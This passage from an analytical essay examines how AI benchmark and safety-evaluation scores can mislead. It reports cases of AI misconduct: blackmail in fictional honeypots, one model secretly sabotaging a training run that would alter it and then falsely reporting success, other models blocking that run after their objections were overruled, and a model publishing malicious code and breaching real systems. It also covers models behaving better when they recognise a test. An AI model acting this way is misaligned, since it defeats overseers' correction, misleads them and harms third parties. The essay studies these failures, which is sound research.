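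and the average for the others is −0.06. Training will tend to make mentions of the grader more common, although nobody decided to reward them.

The calculation does not show why those attempts passed more often. Thinking about the grader may have helped the model find a shortcut. Or the model may mention graders mostly when it reasons carefully, in which case the careful reasoning caused the extra passes. Fixing the grader would remove the advantage in the first case but not in the second.

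Researchers also have to recognise a trait such as reward-seeking before they can count how often it occurs. Mentions of a grader are easy to count, but that count misses cases where a model acts on its beliefs about the grader without mentioning it.

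## Safety evaluations used as training targets

Scores on safety evaluations can become training targets, just as coding scores can. When someone catches a model misbehaving, the developer builds a test that reproduces the problem, changes the training until the score improves, and announces that the problem is fixed. In its study of o3, OpenAI warns that this process may favour models that misbehave only in situations that seem unmonitored, because developers build the tests from misbehaviour they have caught.

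In 2025, Anthropic tested models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model reading a company's email learns that the company plans to wipe it and that the employee in charge of the wipe is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score.

### What a perfect score can mean

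A model could get a perfect score on this test because it had become unwilling to harm people for its own ends, because it had only learned to behave when its email mentions both a shutdown and a secret, or because it recognises the scene as a safety test and behaves well in tests. OpenAI could not settle the same question about o3's better results on Log Falsification.

More runs of the same test can't separate these explanations, because they all predict the same result. An unfamiliar scenario can help. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model whose character has changed would misbehave in 1% of runs of a new scenario, and a model that has only learned the old one would misbehave in 20%. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 20 runs is

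0.99²⁰ = 0.82 for the first model and 0.80²⁰ = 0.01 for the second

A clean result would therefore favour a real change by about 70 to 1. But if the model behaves well because it recognises the new scenario as a test too, the clean result is weak evidence of how it will behave in deployment.

### Training on near-copies of the blackmail test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, the detailed version of Anthropic's post, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model on imitations of the test. They started from Claude Sonnet 4, whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the model could not have read about it. They measured how often it took the harmful option in three honeypots, which are scenarios built to tempt a model into misbehaving, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

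For training, the researchers used Claude to write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, each of which gave an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 to imitate them. This reduced the rate of harmful choices only from 22% to 15%.

The responses in those transcripts often ignored the unethical option without discussing it. The researchers generated new responses by giving the model extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and think carefully about its role, and deleted these instructions before training. The new responses explained why the harmful option was wrong, and training on them worked far better.

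In a quite different dataset, called "difficult advice", a user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. The table shows how often Sonnet 4 made harmful choices after each kind of training.

| Training data | Tokens | Harmful choices in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies, AI resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, AI resists and explains why | about 30 million | about 3% |
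| The same, more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows have the same honeypot score, but one behaved better in other tests, which a developer who looked only at the honeypots would have missed. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour in held-out automated audits, which cover a broader range of situations. The model trained on difficult advice did better on an older version of those audits.

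These experiments used supervised fine-tuning because it is quicker to repeat. Kutasov and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on the same scenarios, with suitable rewards, had similar effects, but they give no separate figures for it.

The researchers describe the blackmail test as held out, but they also used honeypot scores to compare many versions of their training data, so the honeypots served as development tests. Luck in choosing among datasets could make the best version look a point or two better than it is, but it could hardly explain a fall from 22% to 1%. The broader audits are therefore more useful evidence that the advice data improved the model in general.

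Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on the near-copies. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. This fits the experiment, although those models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in other ways.

The original failure also looks like a failure to generalise. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think it did not carry over to a model acting on its own. Sonnet 4 also sabotaged cancer research more often when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude, so part of its good behaviour may have depended on the name.

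Varied training material that did not resemble the honeypots helped with this problem. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written description of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. In another, the researchers added varied instructions and tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations used for reinforcement learning. The model never needed the tools, but its honeypot scores improved slightly faster than without these additions.

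### New scenarios for models that passed

Models with the same perfect score on the blackmail test can behave very differently in a new scenario. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models the role of an AI agent on a fictional research project. The team plans to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent learns that it has objected to the plan on welfare grounds, that the project lead has overruled it and restricted its posting rights, and that the training run starts that night.

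Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the run 19 times and hid what it had done in 11 of those cases. In one transcript, it replaced the data that controlled the removal with zeros, then reported that the run had completed successfully.

All five Claude models sometimes blocked or changed the run without permission, but they always told the team. Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 11, Opus 4.5 in 8, Opus 4.8 in 5 and Opus 4.7 in 2. The blackmail test does not show these differences because all five models get the same score on it.

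Openly stopping an experiment is much milder than blackmail, and some people might approve of it. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that produce failures, and refined this one mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.7's low rate may only mean that they did not find the version that would make it fail. The results show that this kind of misbehaviour can occur, but not how often it would occur in ordinary work.

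### Anti-scheming training

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend, and deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. According to Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, the training significantly reduced covert misbehaviour in the tests but did not eliminate it. The models also became better at recognising when their alignment was being tested, which made the improvement harder to interpret.

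Hobbhahn (2025), the head of Apollo, reports in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert harmful behaviour in Apollo's experiments became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being evaluated, and less common when they added it.

This can distort a comparison of scores before and after training. Let a be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test. Then

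misbehaviour in the test = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose a hypothetical model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it recognises that it is being tested and in 30% when it does not. If it recognises the test 10% of the time, its measured misbehaviour rate is 28%. If training raises recognition to 60% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 18%. The developer sees a 10-point improvement, but the model still misbehaves in 30% of runs when it does not recognise a test.

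Greater awareness of being tested does not necessarily distort a model's safety score. If a model misbehaved in 30% of runs whether or not it recognised the test, its score would stay at 30% however often it recognised the test. To interpret a safety score, researchers therefore need to know both how often the model recognises tests and how much that changes its behaviour.

### Anthropic's case that contamination is limited

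Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 argues that the model's safety scores were not seriously contaminated. Anthropic accepts that training on examples from its alignment tests would probably make them unreliable. It also accepts, citing Goodhart's law, that tests predict behaviour in new situations less well when they closely resemble the training environments.

Anthropic's answer relies mostly on how it produces the tests. A program writes many of the scenarios afresh for each audit, and the auditor can follow up on surprising behaviour. None of the test scenarios went into training. Anthropic did train on separate model-written examples for some problems, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but not for the most serious forms of sabotage it tests for. The fixed public datasets it used contain canary strings, unusual character sequences that let developers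 find and remove copies from training data. Anthropic also says it did not build close imitations of those datasets for training.

These precautions deal well with leaked test items and with the kind of direct imitation used in training Sonnet 4.5, but they still allow a developer to select training methods by their results on the tests. According to Kutasov and colleagues, lessons from their experiments account for most of the changes to safety training data between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and Anthropic applied the techniques to every released model from Opus 4.5 on. Anthropic therefore chose its training methods partly by their results on the honeypots, even though it left imitations of the honeypots out of the training data. Freshly written scenarios also prevent a model from memorising a particular test, but the model can still learn what such tests tend to look like.

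Anthropic offers some direct evidence that its audits work. In one exercise, it instructed older Claude models to show peculiar behaviours, and an automated auditor identified the behaviour in seven cases out of ten without human help. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran most of its important evaluations both normally and while suppressing the internal activity associated with being tested. It also used the real instructions and tools from Claude Code in many tests. It found that awareness of being tested moderately affected Opus 4.6, mainly its willingness to go along with misuse, and judged that real usage data and the other checks compensated for this.

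### Cybersecurity incidents that the audits missed

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

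Anthropic writes that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted targets.

The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the subject of the *Sabotage Risk Report*. This doesn't refute the report's main conclusion that Opus 4.6 has no consistent harmful goals of its own. Anthropic found that the models in all four incidents were still trying to finish the assigned exercise. The report had also allowed for rare misbehaviour in untested situations.

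The incidents also do not show that the safety scores were contaminated. An audit can miss a problem because training on similar tests has hidden it or because no test covers it, and Anthropic's account suggests that the tests did not cover this behaviour. Either way, a good score gave customers no warning of it.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise and added similar tests to its pre-release checks. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about using the lower rate to predict how they would behave on real systems.

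During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Mythos 5 also attacked real people outside the exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they are aware of being tested.

Anthropic has some evidence that improved training helps. It used a new held-out evaluation to measure biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing the task. Biased reasoning had generally become less common in successive Claude models, and adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced it further.

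### Evaluation awareness in current models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a measure of evaluation awareness that does not depend on what the model writes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a specific choice.

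| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

As cheema points out, the card gives little idea of how much awareness of being tested changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that suspects a test might act more carefully to make a good impression, or more recklessly because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Readers therefore can't tell whether to expect better or worse behaviour in deployment than in the audits.

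Apollo had a similar difficulty evaluating OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, and Apollo had only three days to test it. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

The test awareness that Astra expressed in writing can hardly explain the whole improvement. If Astra mentioned testing in 51% of the label runs and every falsification came from the other 49%, the rate in those other runs would still be only 0.17% / 0.49 = 0.35%, about a hundredth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Awareness could explain the improvement only if Astra also recognised the test in many runs without mentioning it, which Apollo's results cannot rule out.

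Counting mentions of testing in a model's written reasoning may also become less informative. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. Many monitors also read an agent's reasoning, so if the reasoning revealed less, both the monitors and the counts would miss more.

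### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Comparing runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't is a weak way to measure the effect of awareness. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the research project in 7 of the 12 runs in which it said it suspected an evaluation and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. That difference could be due to chance. Even a large difference might not show that awareness caused the sabotage, because an implausible detail in the scenario could make the model both suspicious and more likely to sabotage.

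In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) varied what agents knew about a test. The test used long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the test measured moved the rate substantially in opposite directions.

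That may help explain why Claude Fable 5.2 took far fewer shortcuts when peralice added a sentence about a benchmark of agent behaviour, since the sentence also contained a hint about what the test measured.

Hsu and Arnesen also compared the evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six models they studied did worse in the evaluations, so the tests understated their safety. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the test's purpose. Repeated training on a safety evaluation could correct such misunderstandings and raise the score even if behaviour in real use stayed the same.

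Mythos 5's behaviour shows that a model's stated belief about whether it is being tested may have little influence on what it does. Anthropic restarted the model partway through the PyPI incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) similarly found that, in simulated versions of the UK institute's incident, the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful actions in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model states in its reasoning that the victims are simulated.

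## Test scores compared with performance in real use

Software is the field where researchers have come closest to measuring the full gap between a model's score and the value of its work. Coding benchmarks take many of their tasks from real projects, whose maintainers can judge whether they would accept a model's solution.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a reported problem, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. Hidden tests check whether the patch fixes the problem without breaking anything else. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older version and filtered out those that seemed unfair. AI developers soon reported scores on it with most major model releases.

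In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation that the description did not ask for. For example, one task's tests fail any solution without a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. The description for one task covers a single problem, but the tests check fixes for three.

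Such faults make scores too low, but memorization can make them too high. OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option called edit_only that the task description didn't mention. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the option from the release notes of Django, the web framework that the task came from.

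The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. By April 2026 the top score was 93.9%, according to one of the benchmark's creators in a Hacker News discussion, *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. A model with that score fails about 30 tasks, so it must pass at least 50 of the 82 faulty ones. It may infer the unstated requirements from the rest of the code or have memorized them.

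Epoch AI once estimated the error rate of SWE-bench Verified at 5–10%, which it described as relatively low. By September 2026, it had labelled the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch also reports there that scores rose significantly when it upgraded its agent software and test environments in February 2026.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. OpenAI notes that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of the 80.3% came from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already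 dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

METR (2026) measured how often a patch that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests would satisfy the project's maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches from five models, ranging from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

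Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%.

Even after the adjustment for maintainers' strictness toward human patches, the acceptance rate was on average 24 points lower than the test score, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points, so this strictness accounts for about 11 points.

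Some rejected patches worked but ignored the project's conventions or were needlessly long. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem, so the tests had missed real failures.

The tasks stayed the same and only the grader changed, so this comparison measures the proxy gap almost directly. It doesn't capture any drop in performance on new or unfamiliar tasks. It also understates what the models could do with help, because they got one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

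METR also checked whether the tests rejected valid work by showing maintainers 31 patches that had failed them, covering 27 problems. The tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only one problem. OpenAI's audit may have found faulty tests more often because it examined tasks that a strong model kept failing, where such tests are likely to be more common.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark based on whether maintainers would accept a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 projects, who also listed the requirements a patch must meet before they would accept it. A patch that misses any requirement scores zero. Other patches get a weighted score that also reflects qualities such as style and readability.

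One task asks for a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output is correct today, but if a programmer later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line of each multi-line warning will be separated from the rest. The patch would pass an ordinary test of its output, but it violates the maintainer's requirements.

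Version 2.0 followed in October 2026. The table shows some of the scores that Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives for the same models on both recent versions.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
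| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

The share of acceptable patches is at least as high as these scores, since an acceptable patch can still lose marks for style.

Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by 10 points on version 1.1 of Cognition's benchmark and by 28 on version 2.0. The gap may have grown because developers of the weaker models had tuned them to tasks like those in the older version. But Cognition also made the new version harder. Its reference solutions change 67% more files, and its tasks have 43% more compulsory requirements. Greater difficulty could widen the gap between models without any overfitting. The same problem makes the MaxxBench results hard to interpret.

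Outsiders can't check much of this, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent leaks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page rates that version "Not enough info".

### Models tuned for SWE-bench

METR compared two graders on the same tasks. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, a study from the programming-tools company JetBrains, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) compared different tasks within one project. They chose Django because it supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They reasoned that if tuning for SWE-bench makes a model better at programming, the model should also improve at other work on Django's code.

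The study created three kinds of task with 359 test examples. In generation, the model writes the body of a missing function. In completion, it finishes a half-written one. In repair, it uses an error report to find and fix the fault in a damaged function. The study also used 341 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles.

The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each of seven published checkpoints and the model it started from. DeepSWE-Preview was trained by reinforcement learning, and the other six were trained to imitate recorded attempts at SWE-bench-style tasks.

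| Checkpoint | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview (reinforcement learning) | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
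| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |

Outside SWE-bench, 18 of the 28 scores fell and 10 rose. The largest falls were for SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B, which sometimes did not follow the required answer format. Without those two models, 11 scores fell and 9 rose, and most of the changes were small.

The one checkpoint trained by reinforcement learning did the least damage to scores on the four other tests, which changed by an average of +1.2 points, compared with +19.2 on SWE-bench. This resembles the results of Xi and colleagues, whose agents improved greatly in their training environment and slightly elsewhere. A single checkpoint with a different starting model is not enough to show that reinforcement learning transfers better than imitation.

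Generation improved in six of the seven checkpoints, but repair got worse in six. The decline in repair is surprising because SWE-bench tests bug fixing.

Part of the explanation may be that SWE-bench requires a model to work as an agent. The untuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote 64.1% of the missing Django functions correctly but solved only 7.0% of SWE-bench Verified. It could already write Django code, so it probably lacked the ability to search a project, edit files and run commands over many steps. Shibaev and colleagues asked for answers in a single reply without tools, so their tasks could not measure improvement in that ability. Their results are strong evidence that a higher SWE-bench score does not imply better programming in general, but weaker evidence that the tuned models learned nothing useful.

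Shibaev and colleagues also trained two Qwen models on each of the three Django tasks, again by imitation. Each of the six models improved at the task it was trained on. On the other two tasks and LiveCodeBench, 13 scores fell and five rose.

These models are small and narrowly trained. Shibaev and colleagues accept that the evidence is better for large general-purpose models, whose developers usually report gains on many benchmarks, including some unrelated to code.

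### Peak ability and reliability

A model can be able to do a task and still fail it often. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then in k attempts

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

probability that all succeed = p^k

A model that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts, but the chance that it succeeds in all eight is only 0.9⁸ = 0.43. A user who needs an agent to complete eight separate jobs properly would therefore be disappointed more than half the time. To have a 90% chance of completing all eight, the model would need to succeed on 98.7% of individual attempts.

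A benchmark average of 90% does not show how reliable a model is on any particular task. The model might have a 90% chance of success on every task, and so pass eight attempts in a row at the same task only 43% of the time. Or it might always solve nine tasks out of ten and never solve the tenth, in which case a user could learn which tasks to avoid and safely delegate the rest.

Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

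Their strictest measure estimates the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which makes 16 correct answers. For a question with c correct answers out of six, they take the proportion of all possible sets of four answers that contain no mistake:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. They then multiply the results for the four questions. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family has an accuracy of 96%, but its score for that family is 5/15, or 33%.

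The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the strict measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They gave at least one correct answer in every family.

If mistakes were spread evenly, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the time. The actual average is much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in certain questions. Across all the models, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. The best models seem dependable on most of these questions, with many of the exceptions involving looking closely at a picture.

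People also make mistakes on these questions. Individual testers, working without a calculator or other tools, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even after Kelly and colleagues had removed those that fewer than three of four testers solved. They did not test people repeatedly, so nobody knows how consistent people are compared with models. They kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so models should fail less often on ordinary easy questions.

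Reinforcement learning may do little to reduce rare failures, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all pass. With groups of eight attempts, a model that succeeds 98% of the time will pass every attempt in 85% of groups. A developer who drops tasks the model nearly always solves will also rarely see these failures. Kelly and colleagues did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so their results do not show whether training made them more or less consistent.

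### Evidence that models have improved in general

Models that score higher on one test tend to score higher on very different ones. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared scores on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, across 34 models from 10 developers. The correlation was 0.72, so differences in one score account for about half of the variation in the other. If developers had merely taught models to pass particular tests, a model's score on one test would be a poor predictor of its score on a very different one.

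Amin also had scores for nine models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. For these models, a single common factor accounts for about 82% of the variation in the three scores. Psychologists use the same kind of analysis to argue for general intelligence in people, who also tend to perform similarly across many tests.

However, a common factor does not have to be general ability. A company with more money can train a larger model and build more environments that resemble each popular benchmark, and both would raise its scores on all of them. Most of the scores also come from the developers, and nine models is a very small sample. The correlation still leaves a lot of room for specialisation, since a GPQA score predicted from a model's SWE-bench score has a 95% margin of about 16 points either way.

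In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used data from thousands of open models to estimate the score that only the top 2% of fine-tuned models exceed for each amount of pretraining computation. If developers were getting steadily better at tuning models to tests, the score for a given amount of computation should have risen over time. On four of six benchmarks, it was nearly stable between successive periods up to March 2025.

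Mathematics was the main exception, as scores kept rising. Overfitting could explain the rise, but so could better training methods. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that leaked questions had inflated leading models' scores on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition. However, their method might miss a developer who trained on imitations of the questions. A stable level could also mean that developers were tuning to the tests just as heavily at the start.

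Solutions to open problems avoid these difficulties. Overfitting to old tests cannot produce them, because no training set can contain an answer that nobody has found. Kelly and colleagues mention two examples from 2026. One is formally verified progress, made with AI, on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. The other is a reported formalisation, in the proof-checking software Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

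But discoveries are evidence of what a model can do at its best. If a model proves a theorem in 1% of its attempts, 500 independent attempts give it a 99% chance of at least one proof, and a proof checker can reject the failures. A customer who wants a bug fixed has no such checker and will not read 500 patches. Mathematics with a proof checker is also unusually close to the conditions of RLVR, so success there does not show that the ability carries over to work that nobody can grade automatically.

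Forecasts offer another way to check whether progress has been mostly an illusion created by tests. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated progress, including on benchmarks. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Test scores could be inflated, but revenue is harder to explain that way. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they reached $100 billion by July. Customers can overpay for a disappointing product for a while, but this much spending suggests that many find the models useful.

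### Other reasons for disappointing results

Real tasks often leave out information that a benchmark would provide. Cognition contrasts its own short task descriptions with one from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which lists the features the program does not need and states the exact speed it must reach. A model new to a project, like a new employee, has to work out unwritten rules that a longtime colleague would already know. Some of the resulting failures have nothing to do with training, but others may come from training only on complete task descriptions.

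Much valuable work also has no clear grader. For example, software maintainers care whether code will be easy to change in five years, and no test run today can measure that. Even an AI developer who ignored benchmarks would find it hard to train for such qualities, so models would probably still be better at passing tests than at writing maintainable code.

Slow adoption can hide a model's abilities. In early 2025 METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down, when the best models could solve 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. People need time to learn which jobs to hand over to AI, and companies need time to reorganise their work. These delays can explain why a capable model has had little effect on an organisation's output, but not why a maintainer rejects a particular patch.

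### How much of the gap is overfitting?

In METR's software data, the gap between test scores and adjusted acceptance rates grew by about 9.6 points a year. At that rate, the gap would have widened from roughly 16 points to 28 over the 15 months between the oldest and newest models. If training towards the tests caused all of this growth and none of the original gap, such training would account for roughly 12 of the 28 points, or about two fifths.

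The yearly estimate is very uncertain. Its standard error is 5.5 points, and the estimate falls to 4.1 points when METR counts only models that led the field when they were released. The estimate could also be too low, since developers may already have been training towards the tests in 2024.

The details of the reviews are also mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its patches that passed the tests but did not work, as one would expect from training against weak tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, which the tests do not measure.

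Overfitting therefore probably explains a minority of the gap for these general-purpose models, and incomplete tests and missing context explain more. For the small checkpoints in the JetBrains study, most of the gain on SWE-bench was specific to that kind of task. The newest model in METR's study is more than a year old, and cheating rates now differ greatly between developers, so overfitting's share of the gap could be much larger for some current models than for others. A developer could measure this share directly by having maintainers review patches from checkpoints saved before and after reinforcement learning, then comparing the rise in the acceptance rate with the rise in the test score.

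## Training and testing methods that improve reliability beyond the test

Most remedies for overfitting address only one of the three gaps. Training a model with new tools, for example, doesn't stop a faulty grader from rewarding shortcuts.

### Hundreds of generated environments

Agents that Xi and colleagues trained in a single environment gained an average of 41.5 points in that environment and 3.4 in others. Training in many more environments is the obvious way to narrow this gap, but Patel asked Sutskever why becoming superhuman at coding competitions would not by itself make a model a more tasteful programmer. One testable part of his question is whether each new environment teaches some general skill or only adds to the cases the model has practised.

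*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) presents 400 hand-built environments, each a program that generates problems and checks answers. In one, the model sorts a list of numbers. In another, the model integrates the derivative of a function that the program selects. The program compares the answer with the original function, so it never has to integrate.

Each environment starts with its easiest problems. When the model solves at least 90% of the problems at the current hardest level, the program adds a harder level and eventually drops the easiest. This keeps the problems hard enough to be useful as the model improves.

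The researchers trained four models, with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, keeping the training set-up otherwise identical. Models trained on larger collections consistently did better on 2,500 test problems from 50 other environments. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so having more problems does not explain the improvement.

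Better coverage might explain it, though. Suppose that environments fall into 40 equally common families, and that practice in one environment helps only with others in its family. After training in n random environments, the chance that a new environment belongs to a practised family is 1 − (39/40)ⁿ.

| Training environments | 1 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a new environment is in a practised family | 2.5% | 10% | 33% | 99.8% |

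Scores in unseen environments would rise steadily even though the model had learned nothing that carried over from one family to another.

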